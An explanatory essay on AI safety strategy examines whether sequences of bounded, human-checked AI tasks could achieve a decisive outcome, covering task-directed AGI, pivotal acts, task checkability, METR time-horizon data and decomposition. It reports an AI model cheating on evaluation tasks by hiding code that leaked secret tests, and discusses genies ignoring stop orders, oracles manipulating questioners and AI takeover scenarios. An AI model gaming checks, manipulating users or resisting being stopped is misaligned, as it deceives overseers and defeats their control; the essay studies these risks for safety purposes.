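# Reaching decisive outcomes through sequences of bounded AI tasks

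## The proposal and its five assumptions

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work at least as well as people. AI safety researchers have long worried that a system much more capable than its makers could do irreversible damage while pursuing a goal they had described badly. One response is to give such a system bounded tasks instead of a large goal. The system can complete a bounded task with limited effort, time and resources, and more effort after that brings no further gain. People would check each result, choose the next task, and build something large out of many finished pieces.

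The hope is to use a sequence of bounded AI tasks to reach a decisive outcome, meaning one that largely settles who can shape what follows, or whether a catastrophe can still happen.

Suppose a government sets up a national programme to protect its power grid, communications and armed forces against any attack a hostile AI could mount, a defence no rival could match. The programme has one very capable AI system. It could tell the system to make the country safe and let it work on its own. Or a team of officials and engineers could give the system several thousand smaller jobs, deciding each time what to ask for next. They might ask for a proof that one piece of network software has no flaws of a certain type, then for the design of one sensor, then for the layout of one factory.

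### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

Much of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Katja Grace, who led an online reading group on the book, summarised his three main types of advanced AI in *Superintelligence 15* (2014). An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for another. A sovereign acts on its own in the world, pursuing goals that may be very long-range. In the national programme, an oracle would write a report on how to secure a substation, a genie would secure the substation and stop, and a sovereign would look after the country's security indefinitely.

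Researchers were already using the contrast before the book. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a paper from the Oxford research centre that Bostrom directed, treats genies and sovereigns as obviously dangerous and examines whether oracles, which seem more benign, really are.

The types overlap because each can imitate the others. Someone who asks an oracle for the easiest way to get a command executed may receive step-by-step instructions, or even the source code for a genie. A genie ordered only to answer questions is in effect an oracle. Bostrom concluded that the types differ in the precautions they allow, but hardly at all in what they could ultimately achieve. People can isolate an oracle from the world more easily than a genie. With a genie, they lose most of that isolation, but it still pauses between orders.

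Bostrom doubted that the pause was worth much by itself, because a genie whose final goal is to carry out its current order will ignore an order to stop. For oracles, he suggested giving the system the goal of answering one question, having it shut down once it delivers the answer, and resetting the machine before asking the next. An oracle that instead aimed for accuracy across all its future questions would have an incentive to manipulate people into asking easier ones.

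### Task-based AGI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, took the genie as the starting point for a research programme. The central definition is in Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, a page in an online encyclopaedia for which he wrote much of the material on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend). A task-based AGI follows a series of orders from people, each of limited scope. Limited scope here means that the order has a point of completion, and that the system does not prefer worlds in which the task is ever more thoroughly done. "Bring this substation up to the published standard" has such a point. "Make the grid as secure as possible" does not, since there is always something more to do. (Whether an order that sounds finite really limits the effort is a harder matter, with tests of its own.)

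Yudkowsky gives four reasons why such a system might be safer to build than a sovereign. It can ask its users questions before and during a task, provided it recognises when a situation is ambiguous. Its powers can stay limited, since it needs only enough ability for the current task, whereas a sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could. Its tasks are limited in space and time. Its goals are also easier to specify. Explaining "cure cancer" to a machine so that it doesn't kill the patients is difficult, but it may well be simpler than fully describing everything people value.

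He thinks the change might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". In the comments on the Arbital page, he gives a probability of over 50% that a sovereign is a lot harder to build. That leaves a real possibility that nearly all the difficulty lies in getting an AI to do anything its makers specify, in which case restricting it to tasks would make the problem only slightly easier. He also names an obvious disadvantage, the continuing temptation for whoever gives the orders.

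In the same comments, he describes how people would use the system. They give it a short-term objective, and it describes a plan and the probable consequences for them to check. It then carries out the plan while avoiding unnecessary side effects. They review what happened and make another request.

### The pivotal act

A bounded task can be useful without being important enough for this proposal. Yudkowsky calls an action that is important enough a pivotal act, meaning one that greatly improves the odds of surviving advanced AI. Arbital's *Pivotal act* formally defines it as an action that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later". Researchers once used "pivotal" for catastrophes too, but since late 2021 they have reserved it for good events that secure a win or make one much more likely.

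The definition is deliberately strict, because under a looser one almost any project could qualify by claiming some tenuous influence on the far future. Curing cancer or proving the Riemann hypothesis does not count, because neither would change the danger from AI. A limited AI that scans fifty human researchers and runs them as software at 10,000 times normal speed does count. The researchers would have more than 190 years to work on alignment in one calendar week. They might still fail, but the best strategy for everyone else would change drastically once they were running.

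In a written debate with the AI researcher Richard Ngo in September 2021, Yudkowsky argued that the first AGI projects will have to use their AGI to prevent others from destroying the world with the technology. He starts from a best case in which most of the social problems have gone well. Even then, he expects that only a very few actors will have AGI for somewhere between three months and two years after it exists and can be scaled up to dangerous levels. Those few may be careful enough not to scale it too far, but the technology will spread, and one of its many holders will scale it up until it destroys the world. Somebody therefore has to use the initial period to prevent that. He thinks this will require AGI because if people could do it without AGI, they could do it today, and he knows of no such act.

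His usual example is an AI that builds self-replicating machines to melt every GPU, the type of chip used to train most AI systems. He uses it to convey roughly how much power the real act would take, not as a proposal.

Ngo was not convinced that the situation would be like this. He expected the first systems of roughly human ability to create great wealth and useful science, and people to take AGI much more seriously by then. He complained that the pivotal-act framing "builds in doom by default". A commenter quoted in *Pivotal acts means something specific* similarly objects that the term "pivotal act" draws an artificial line between possible actions and nudges people towards heroic ones, when complex systems mostly become safer in other ways.

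Andrew Critch, another alignment researcher, accepts that humanity needs a large change of course but objects to one institution making it alone. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* he argues that a laboratory with plans to burn everyone else's GPUs would frighten its competitors into racing to act first. He prefers a pivotal process, in which several states and companies each put a different part of the change in place. In the invented example, several countries would each build a piece of the defence. This requires coordination, which he admits is very difficult.

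### Safe tasks look too weak

If Yudkowsky's argument is right, at least in outline, the project needs a pivotal act that a limited AI can perform. Arbital treats this as the central question for every limited-AI proposal: for which pivotal act would it be much safer to build an AI that can perform it but can't do certain other things?

The safe end is easy to reach, since a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it is perfectly safe. A more serious candidate is an AI that searches for proofs of theorems people have chosen in advance. A simple program checks each proof and then discards it, so nobody reads text the AI could have used to manipulate them. According to Arbital's *Oracle*, this design might well be safe, but nobody can see how to save the world with it.

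Yudkowsky would accept such a bargain if somebody found one. He told Ngo that if a machine-checkable proof of one theorem slightly beyond human reach would save the world, a fairly shallow theorem-prover might be enough, and building it would become the obvious line of research. He did not think helping with alignment was that kind of task. Ngo imagined a system trained on scientific experiments lasting a few hours or days. It would reason powerfully over that span but lose track over a week or a month, because its training had never rewarded long-term memory. Yudkowsky agreed that limiting how far back a system can attend is a sensible tactic, but he did not think it would make the problem safe, even in combination with other tactics. He asked what people would then do with the intelligence they had weakened.

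The proposed answer is to use the bounded AI many times. Neither the sensor design nor the software proof can protect a country, but several thousand such results might. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who is more optimistic than Yudkowsky, comes close to this idea in the Arbital comments on *Task-directed AGI*. He writes that if a genie depends on people's ability to find short-term strategies that achieve long-term value, the relevant ability is that of people working with other genies. He calls this a key fact. Yudkowsky's genie carries out an order without forecasting how the order will serve a long-term goal. The result is good if its users have correctly connected their short-term goals to the long-term outcome.

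Connecting the tasks is therefore a separate job. A sequence is the ordered set of bounded tasks together with the decisions that connect them. The executor is whatever carries out a single task, in this example the AI that designs the sensor. The planner chooses the tasks, orders them and decides what to do with each result. In this example, the planner is the programme's team of officials and engineers, but a planner need not be entirely human. Christiano suggested a variant in which the system consults a person only occasionally, and otherwise predicts what instruction the person would have given and follows that.

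### The five assumptions

For the sequence to achieve what one dangerous task would have achieved, and to do it more safely, five things have to be true:

1. People can divide a decisive goal into bounded tasks.
2. People can check each task.
3. If every step is safe, the whole is safe.
4. The planner is trustworthy and able enough.
5. The sequence finishes before rivals stop it or overtake it.

Assumption 1 is that the goal can be decomposed, meaning divided into smaller tasks whose results combine to achieve it. It must be possible to divide the national defence into proofs, sensors and factory layouts without leaving out anything essential. If one of the remaining jobs is to work out how everything should fit together against an enemy cleverer than us, the programme must be able to divide that job too, or do it without the AI.

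For assumption 2 to hold, the engineers must be able to check that the sensor works, and that it does nothing else, with less effort than it would take to design one themselves. Mathematical proofs are the easiest case, since a mechanical procedure can verify a proof that no person could have found. Results about the real world are often too large to inspect in full. Grace points out in *Superintelligence 15* that a person who reads a short description of a complicated future depends on the AI to direct their attention to the details that matter.

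Assumption 3 is that safety composes. A property composes if the whole has it whenever every part has it. Being made of steel composes, but weighing less than a kilogram does not, because many light parts can make a heavy machine. The proposal assumes that a harmless sensor, a harmless network and a harmless control program remain harmless after the engineers connect them.

Assumption 4 makes two demands of the officials who direct the programme, and they could meet one without the other. They will end up holding a defence that no rival can match, and they must not use it for other purposes. They must also be good enough at strategy to see which few thousand tasks, in which order, will produce a working defence.

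Assumption 5 concerns the time limit in Yudkowsky's argument, which is two years at most. Suppose the defence takes 3,000 tasks and each needs one day of human review. Reviewing them one at a time would take more than eight years. Reviewing five at a time would just fit within the limit, as long as few tasks had to wait for the results of others. Smaller tasks would each be easier to check, but there would be more of them.

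Christiano thinks the delay from keeping people involved could grow much faster than this. To make one decision well, a person may need advice from AI systems, and those systems in turn need people to make decisions for them. If each decision requires two more, there are 1,024 decisions ten layers down. A system that acts on predictions of what people would say avoids most of that delay, and a less careful rival could leave people out entirely. A commenter replying to Critch expects safety-conscious projects to be much slower than their rivals anyway, and so is extremely reluctant to add any step that is not crucial for alignment.

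## What makes a task bounded and checkable

Yudkowsky's *Task (AI goal)*, on Arbital, defines a task as a goal that a system can satisfy as fully as possible using limited space, time and effort. An order can sound finite without limiting the effort spent on it. Yudkowsky analyzes an example from Disney's version of the sorcerer's apprentice story, in which Mickey Mouse orders an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and it keeps pouring until the workshop floods.

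### The enchanted broom

Suppose Mickey words his order carefully. He wants the cauldron at least 90% full by 1 p.m., and the broom scores 1 if that happens and 0 if it doesn't. The order covers one cauldron and has a deadline, and no outcome scores higher than 1, so it seems the broom should stop once the cauldron is full.

But the broom can never be certain that the cauldron is full. Its cameras may be faulty, or its memory may be corrupt. If it picks the plan with the highest expected score, it is really maximizing a probability:

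expected score = 1 × P(full) + 0 × P(not full) = P(full)

Suppose this probability is 99.9% after the last bucket anyone would think necessary. One more bucket might raise it to 99.91%, and another to 99.911%. Under the broom's rule, each plan with another bucket is better than the one before, and none reaches 100%, so the broom keeps pouring as hard as it can.

Yudkowsky's repair keeps the scoring rule but changes how the broom chooses a plan. The broom now accepts any plan with an expected score of at least 0.95, carries it out and does nothing more. He thinks this makes the order a true task, as far as anyone knows, because ever more strenuous plans no longer count as improvements.

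The repaired broom can still flood the workshop, since flooding is one way to be 95% sure of a full cauldron and the rule doesn't forbid wasted effort. It could also destroy the world at five past one, because the order covers nothing after the deadline. And it may contain a subprocess, perhaps one that manages memory, that optimizes for maximum efficiency. Limiting the broom's goal doesn't limit that subprocess, so Yudkowsky wants every subprocess to have its own limit.

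### Four kinds of bound

The broom's remaining faults show that "bounded" can mean at least four things:

- A bound on the goal means that some state counts as finished, and the system gains nothing by going beyond it.
- A bound on resources and time limits the money, energy, computing power and hours the system can use.
- A bound on effects keeps the changes in the world small, or inside an agreed area, including after the task ends.
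- A bound on thinking stops the system from searching, planning or improving itself more than the task needs.

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, defines an AI service in a way that covers only part of this list. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he describes advanced AI as a growing collection of services instead of a single agent. A service delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. The definition doesn't limit what people do with the results. Drexler also doesn't want to limit what the system knows. He argues that engineers can keep a system focused on a narrow task while it draws on very broad knowledge of the world.

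Yudkowsky would like tighter limits on the thinking itself. The principle in Arbital's *Limited AGI* is to avoid running a dangerous search at all, instead of running it and trying to ensure that it returns a safe answer. This is hard to arrange in a general system, which has no separate modules for thinking about cars and about planes, so its makers can't simply build one weaker than the other. More computing power and ability are also useful for almost any goal, so its makers would have to remove the incentive to acquire them in many places.

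Limiting a task in one way does very little to guarantee that it is limited in other ways. For example, a program that must stop after an hour can still, in its first minute, send an email that sets off something much larger.

### Four test cases

Translating a document is the easy case, and Drexler uses it as his example of a service that could be both superintelligent and safe. The task ends when the whole document has been translated. The system may need an enormous amount of knowledge, for instance to work out what a legal phrase implies, but it applies that knowledge only to the given text. The effects depend mostly on what the document already says, so a translated weapons manual is more dangerous than a translated menu.

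The task of designing a protein that binds to a chosen target has a clear end, because chemists can decide in advance how tightly the protein must bind and a laboratory can measure it. The AI system's work can stay inside a computer. But a protein that binds tightly to a molecule in the human body may be a medicine or a poison, depending on what that molecule does, and the binding measurement could be identical for both.

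An AI system might write a twenty-page plan for winning a market in a few minutes, and the task ends when the client has the text. But if the client follows the plan, it may bankrupt competitors and reshape an industry for years. To write a good plan, the system also has to predict what competitors, customers and regulators will do over those years and look for moves that beat them. People hoped to keep the system from doing this kind of long-range strategy by giving it short tasks.

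Drexler is less worried, arguing that superintelligent systems can safely provide design and planning services because high-level design consists of distinct subtasks that don't require an agent, and because human oversight adds value. The argument is convincing for a design that engineers assemble from parts they have reviewed, but less so for a complete strategy that a system gives in answer to one request.

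The task "design a better version of the AI" also produces a finished set of files, but using them creates a system that may not be bounded in any of the four ways. Drexler argues that optimizing an AI system for a bounded task is itself a bounded task. This seems right for a translation system that has to reach a stated accuracy, but making an AI "better" without specifying a task has no such end point. Drexler lists the possibility that AI services could help people build dangerous AGI agents as one of the risks of his model.

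AI companies already use AI for much of this work. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, sent four researchers to the AI company Anthropic for 11 weeks in 2026. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at nearly twice its earlier pace. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, and very tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI. Anthropic's staff told METR that they mainly used the models as assistants, and that fully autonomous contributions were still the smaller part. If so, much of the acceleration came from AI helping with pieces of work that people directed. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't check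 the estimate.

### Checking the result and checking its use

A result is checkable if a reviewer can tell a good one from a bad one with less time, money or skill than it would take to produce one. For example, trying a key in a lock takes a few seconds, while cutting the key takes a locksmith and a machine. The market plan is hard to check because the surest way to find out whether it works is to follow it.

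A check that is easy to run can also give the wrong answer. METR (2026) detected more cheating on software tasks by GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, than by any public model it had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that detailed the expected answer. An automatic check had passed work that didn't meet the specification, and the model's measured ability depended heavily on how METR detected and treated these attempts.

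Even if the check works perfectly and the reviewer knows that the result does everything the order asked for, they still don't know whether it is safe to use.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth illustrates this problem in *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario*. Someone asks a future language model to design a fusion generator that is cheap and simple enough to build in a garage. They build it, it works, and they put the plans online. Soon the whole world has cheap, clean power. They never thought to ask whether someone could easily turn the design into a bomb. The model would have answered yes, but nothing in the request prompted it to mention this. Other people will eventually work out how to do this, and then anyone with a garage can build a thermonuclear weapon.

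The AI in this story met its design specification. It didn't lie or resist control, and it stopped when it had finished. Its effects exceeded their bound only because people used the result. Wentworth points out that nobody can take back information once it is public. A rule limiting the AI to reversible actions would therefore have to stop it from telling people anything, which would make it useless.

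He concludes that a system isn't safe if its safety depends on people asking the right questions. A table saw also relies on its operator, but its dangers are obvious. Powerful AI is most valuable on problems too complicated for people to understand, where they are least likely to know what to ask. He would rather have designers build in protection once, as some table saw makers do with blades that stop when they touch skin, than rely on users to avoid a mistake every time.

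Those chances add up over a long sequence. Suppose reviewers overlook a dangerous use in one task out of a thousand, independently each time. The probability that they overlook none in 3,000 tasks is 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%. A commenter on Wentworth's post objected that people learn from accidents, so the rate should keep falling. If it starts at one in a thousand and halves every 500 tasks, that probability rises to about 49%. This is much better, but still not reassuring if a single oversight could be as bad as the one in the story.

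Other commenters thought Wentworth had described a different problem. One called it a story about dangerous technology becoming available to everyone, which people could address by controlling access to the model. Another pointed out that a bomb-maker needs materials as well as a design. Access controls and the need for materials both make this particular catastrophe less likely. But a small, well-meaning group with exclusive access could still publish the same plans without asking about bombs. They could ask the AI what they had forgotten to ask, though this helps only if they can judge its answers.

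Making the tasks smaller is another possible remedy. In *what are the known difficulties with this alignment approach*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant considers an order to build a fusion reactor that already includes a limit on radiation. Does it also cover toxic chemicals, waste heat, interference from the magnets and escaped self-replicating machines? The list has no obvious end. The reply is to order one subsystem at a time, built with specified robots and parts, and have people check each one. This would rule out many accidents during construction. It wouldn't obviously have helped in Wentworth's story, because someone who is checking a power supply has even less reason to wonder about bombs. (Harm that arises only when people combine the parts is a further difficulty.)

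### How much fits into one task

Limiting the length of tasks is a simple way to keep them small, but the effect of a limit depends on how capable the AI is. METR measures this capability with time horizons, which its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. METR estimates how long skilled people need for tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, mostly by timing them. AI systems attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve that predicts their chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance of success is 50%. It measures task difficulty, not how long the AI works, and AI systems are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

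*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the series up to early 2026. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of about 4 minutes. OpenAI's o1 reached 40 minutes in December 2024, GPT-5 reached 3 hours in August 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours.

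If the national programme had decided in 2023 to give its AI only tasks that a skilled engineer could finish in three hours, the rule would have excluded almost nothing that GPT-4 could do. GPT-5 had about an even chance of completing a three-hour task, and by the time of Opus 4.6 the rule would have excluded many tasks that the system could complete. A limit on the AI's running time would instead have become looser, because a more capable system can get more done in an hour.

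METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the set of tasks it was using, because few of them were hard enough for the model to fail, and finding the upper limit of a model's ability requires such failures. Even for Opus 4.6, as Lee notes, the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The growth rate is more certain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, added the uncertainty in the human times to METR's analysis, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But tenfold increases in task length aren't equally difficult. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

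METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker where a task requires judgment. For example, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Even so, METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" on this work, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

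A computer could score all the older tasks. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's acknowledgement that this makes them less open-ended and reduces the need for value judgments. So METR's growth curve describes tasks that are easy to check, and we may learn little from it about other tasks.

Results from everyday work are lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* report of November 2026 estimates that the company's AI agents completed 46% of its two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam estimates that AI reaches an 80% success rate on tasks of about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google, compared with 4 hours for Mythos Preview on METR's tasks. His OpenAI figure is rough because it includes an adjustment for unclear or impossible requests. A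 programme that needed dependable results would have to use much shorter tasks than the headline horizons suggest.

None of these figures measures what a whole sequence can do. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a thousand one-hour tasks rather than one thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could work on them in parallel. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes new faults that only someone who remembers what they have already tried can understand.

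## What makes an outcome decisive

A thousand finished tasks can do a great deal of good without being decisive, because they may not settle whether a catastrophe can still happen. Suppose the national programme's AI cuts the cost of running the power grid by a third. Everyone in the country would be better off, but a hostile AI could attack the grid as easily as before.

Arbital illustrates the difference with a deck of cards. The aces are superintelligences, red if they turn out well and black if badly, and the dealing continues until an ace appears. A joker that keeps every ace from appearing would be pivotal because it settles the outcome. A card that raises the share of red aces from 10% to 90% would also be pivotal, even though the dealing continues. A card that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% would help but would not be pivotal, and neither would one that slows the dealing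 by 1%.

According to Arbital, strained claims that something is important often rely on it adding to a large pool. A theorem-proving AI would advance mathematics, which can help alignment research, but many other things advance mathematics too. The fifty researchers running as software are different, because there would be no such researchers without the AI.

Bostrom's term "decisive strategic advantage" is narrower, meaning a lead big enough for its holder to achieve complete world domination. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that this depends on the holder's situation, since a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Such an advantage can exist without a decisive outcome, because its holder may not use it. From 1945 to 1949, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. People still argue about whether it could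 have used them to dominate the world, but it didn't try. A decisive outcome can also happen without anyone gaining such an advantage. If every country made its power grid impossible to attack, for example, that would close one route to catastrophe without letting any country dominate the others.

### Cumulative, threshold and relative outcomes

How well a sequence of bounded tasks suits a decisive outcome depends on when the finished pieces become useful.

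A cumulative outcome grows with each contribution. If the grid's software has 3,000 known flaws, each repair removes one way for attackers to get in, and a programme that loses its funding after 2,000 repairs keeps two thirds of the benefit. This structure suits bounded tasks best because reviewers can judge each repair by its own effect, a failed repair usually loses only its own benefit, and the planner doesn't need a complete list of tasks at the start.

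Small contributions can also add up to something decisive. Forty cards that each raised the chance of a red ace by one percentage point would raise it from 50% to 90%, although none would count as pivotal by itself. One of Critch's commenters complained that the definition of a pivotal act rules out such combinations, and asked which small shifts would together move the equilibrium. Simple addition overstates the total, though, because real contributions overlap and people tend to make the easiest improvements first. The fortieth card may therefore add much less than the first.

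A threshold outcome gives little until the last piece is in place. An atomic bomb with too little uranium for a chain reaction produces no nuclear explosion, rather than a smaller one. A sequence can produce such an outcome because workers can make and test many of the components separately. But the planner has to identify every necessary piece, and a programme that stops at 2,999 pieces out of 3,000 achieves almost nothing. Reviewers also get little warning, since a device that does nothing may become extremely dangerous when the last piece is added.

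A relative outcome depends on what capabilities others gain in the meantime. Suppose an attacker needs ten days to break into the grid. The programme then spends a year making a break-in 50 times as laborious, while the attacker's AI becomes 100 times as fast. A break-in now takes five days, so the country is easier to attack than it was at the start, even though every task succeeded. No check on a single task would have revealed this, because reviewers were examining the network rather than the attacker. A sequence of tasks suits a relative outcome only if it makes progress faster than the other side does.

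The same work can have a different structure against a different opponent. Repairing software flaws is cumulative against thieves who try a few common tricks and move on. Against a hostile AI that will find any flaw left open, the 2,999th repair achieves little until somebody makes the last one. If engineers keep adding software, new flaws keep appearing, and the outcome depends on whether defenders or attackers find them first. The national programme set out to withstand any attack by a hostile AI, with a defence no rival could match. Its goal therefore involved both a threshold and a race, even though most of its daily work would look cumulative.

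### The last step

A finished tool changes little until somebody uses it. Every task in the preparation may be harmless, but the action that follows may be large and irreversible.

Yudkowsky's self-replicating machines that melt every GPU are the clearest example of an outcome that takes more than bounded tasks. A planner could order a sensor that recognises a GPU, then a heat source, then a machine that copies itself inside a sealed chamber. Engineers could test each one. But somebody would then have to release the machines in every country, and the machines would have to find all the GPUs on Earth without hurting people or damaging vital infrastructure. Yudkowsky calls this a huge alignment problem, harder than the easiest pivotal act he can see. Nobody could practise the release a thousand times, because the rest of the world would notice the early failures.

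Releasing the machines that melt the GPUs wouldn't be enough. A commenter on Critch's *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) asked what the team should do after the GPUs have melted, when every government considers it an enemy and countries start rebuilding the factories. Another commenter answered that melting the GPUs would not be pivotal unless something also prevented people from building new ones. So the final order has to be closer to "keep the world free of GPUs" than to "melt these GPUs", which means it has no point of completion. People might build the machines entirely through bounded tasks and then have to give them an unbounded one.

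The fifty researchers are a gentler example. At first, starting the computers affects nobody outside the building, and the operators could pause them, though they couldn't make anyone forget what the researchers had already published. Even if the researchers solved the alignment problem, someone would still have to take the last step of using the solution, but they would have had much longer to prepare for it.

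Another of Arbital's candidates is enhancing human intelligence until the best enhanced people are qualitatively smarter than the smartest unenhanced ones. It has no obvious last step. Doctors would treat one person at a time and could stop after any of them, although a patient might not be able to reverse the treatment. An expensive, unreliable method that adds five IQ points doesn't qualify, and a widespread gene therapy that brought everyone up to at least 120 is only a borderline case. Even a method that qualified would probably take too long if Yudkowsky is right that there are two years at most.

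Arbital also lists the design of nanotechnology that would give its operators a direct route to one of the other acts. This places the decisive moment when the operators become able to take the last step, before they take it. That view has some merit, because from then on the outcome depends on one human decision. But it also means that the final design task may be pivotal while looking like any other design task to its reviewer.

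The power needed to carry out a limited final step can be enough to do far more. Christiano makes this point in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect AGI to be lethal. In many of Yudkowsky's examples, an AI laboratory gains a decisive strategic advantage and uses it for a fairly limited policy, such as restricting powerful computers. The same hard power would let the laboratory dictate a new world order, and existing states would correctly see it as a threat to their existence.

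### One act or many contributions

Christiano thinks the notion of a single AI-enabled act is misguided. He says aligned AI systems could shorten the dangerous period by advancing alignment research, demonstrating convincingly how dangerous unaligned AI is, and consuming the "free energy" that an unaligned AI might otherwise have used to grow explosively. Free energy roughly means unclaimed opportunity. If aligned systems have already repaired the vulnerable software and taken the profitable online work, an unaligned newcomer will find it harder to acquire computers and money. Together, these contributions could greatly reduce the risk even if none of them is pivotal.

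Christiano expects early transformative AI systems to learn from smaller tasks with quick feedback, and then to combine these abilities in large collaborative projects. Many people would take part at first, and fewer as automation advanced. This cumulative picture fits bounded tasks well. Christiano still agrees with Yudkowsky that AI systems have a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity, and that the world may well respond unproductively even if everyone recognises the risk.

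Critch's objection is mostly about who acts. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, he reconstructs an argument he says he has heard from dozens of people. Like Yudkowsky's, it starts from the danger that others will build an unsafe AGI, and it concludes that the first group with a safe one should use it to destroy everyone else's hardware. Critch agrees that this danger is real if the world allows other projects to continue. He rejects the conclusion mainly because the argument is worded in terms of what "the group allows", when the group doesn't have to do everything itself. Well before it has AGI, the group will probably have other surprising capabilities that it can show to influential outsiders, who can then help with regulation.

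He also thinks the intention does harm before anyone acts on it. A team that plans to shut down all its competitors will struggle to cooperate with other institutions, and its members will start to distrust one another as it grows. If the team obtains a powerful technology, it will feel pressure to use the technology quickly, before somebody can stop it.

Critch agrees that humanity should develop ways to destroy hardware in an emergency, for instance with electromagnetic pulses, and objects only to AGI developers planning to build them. In his later example of a pivotal process, several states and companies make the internet much more secure and install pulse emitters that shut down any infrastructure that appears to be running rogue AI. He would call the same measures a pivotal act if one institution imposed them.

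Yudkowsky asked who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. He said he had talked about burning GPUs to be frank about how frightening such plans are, and that a vague plan sounds less frightening than it is. Another commenter worried that extra steps and actors would obscure the action that actually produces the outcome and make its flaws harder to spot. The same worry applies to a sequence of 3,000 tasks. Spreading the preparation over many institutions probably makes it less alarming, and disabling one data centre with an emitter is a much smaller act than melting every GPU, but somebody still has to decide to do it in a country that objects.

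Yudkowsky replies more generally that weak contributions don't stop the least careful project. He grants that it would be nice to have an AI that improved public debate by posting scientifically literate arguments, but says another laboratory could still destroy the world six months later.

Some invented numbers show why he finds this so important. Suppose ten projects are going to build dangerous AI. Nine of them each have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the careless tenth has a 90% chance. If the risks are independent, the probability that all ten avoid a catastrophe is

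0.8⁹ × 0.1 ≈ 1.3%

If better alignment research makes the first nine projects perfectly safe, the probability rises to 10%. That is a large improvement, but any further increase has to come from the tenth project.

The tenth project's managers can ignore alignment research, so it may never affect what they do. Christiano's other two contributions might still affect the project. For example, a convincing demonstration could persuade a government to stop it. Wentworth doubts this in the comments on *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, pointing out that frightening results have not led the world to ban gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more dangerous. He considers that an easier case, since people already know why plagues are bad and there is no giant economic incentive to continue.

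Consuming free energy would work even if nobody stopped the project, because it changes the world the careless managers release their AI into. Christiano expects that before any AI can decisively overpower humanity with nanotechnology, other AI systems will have either killed people in more boring ways or radically advanced human research and development. In the second case, the tenth project's AI would face much stronger defences than today's. Whether it could take over would then be a relative outcome, and thousands of ordinary tasks might lower the 90% to, say, 30%. Yudkowsky expects a sufficiently capable AI to turn almost any contact with the outside world into overwhelming power. If he is right, the figure would stay close to 90% until somebody stopped the project.

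## Whether a decisive goal can be divided into bounded tasks

To build the stronger defences that Christiano hopes for, people have to turn the goal of "a country that no hostile AI can break into" into a list of tasks. Assumption 1 requires that such a list exists and that people can write it in time. Large projects make its existence plausible, since companies deliver airliners every week although no single person could build one. But airliner engineers knew roughly what they were building before they divided the work, and people may not know this about the defences.

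### Strong ties inside, weak ties between

*The Architecture of Complexity*, a 1962 essay by the economist Herbert Simon, is a classic account of why division works. Simon calls a system nearly decomposable if its parts form groups, and the parts interact strongly within each group but only weakly between groups.

His example is a building with well-insulated walls between the rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. If the temperatures start out uneven, the cubicles within a room soon reach the same temperature, while the rooms take much longer to even out. Over a short period, you can predict the temperatures in one room and ignore the other rooms. Over a longer period, the other rooms matter, but only through their average temperature. Similarly, the team designing a sensor needs to know a few facts about the factory, such as how precisely it can cut metal, but not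 how it schedules shifts.

How much teams miss by dividing a system depends on how weakly the parts held by different teams interact. Suppose a defence has 100 parts, which makes 4,950 pairs of parts that might affect each other. If ten teams take ten parts each, only 450 of those pairs fall inside a team. The teams would miss 91% of the interactions if every pair mattered equally, but in a nearly decomposable system, most of the other 4,500 pairs interact too weakly to matter.

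Simon also tells a story about two watchmakers whose watches have 1,000 parts. Whenever a telephone call interrupts one of them, the unfinished piece falls apart. The first watchmaker builds each watch in a single run, while the second builds stable pieces of about ten parts and then combines them. If the chance of an interruption is 1% for each part added, the first watchmaker completes about one attempt in 23,000. The second completes about 90% of the small pieces and loses little work when one fails. The result of a bounded task is a stable piece in this sense once people have checked and stored it.

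But the ties Simon describes are weak in normal operation, and the programme expects an attack. The heating controls in a substation hardly affect its switches, so two teams can work on them separately. An attacker who gets into the heating controls will look for any cable or password the two systems share.

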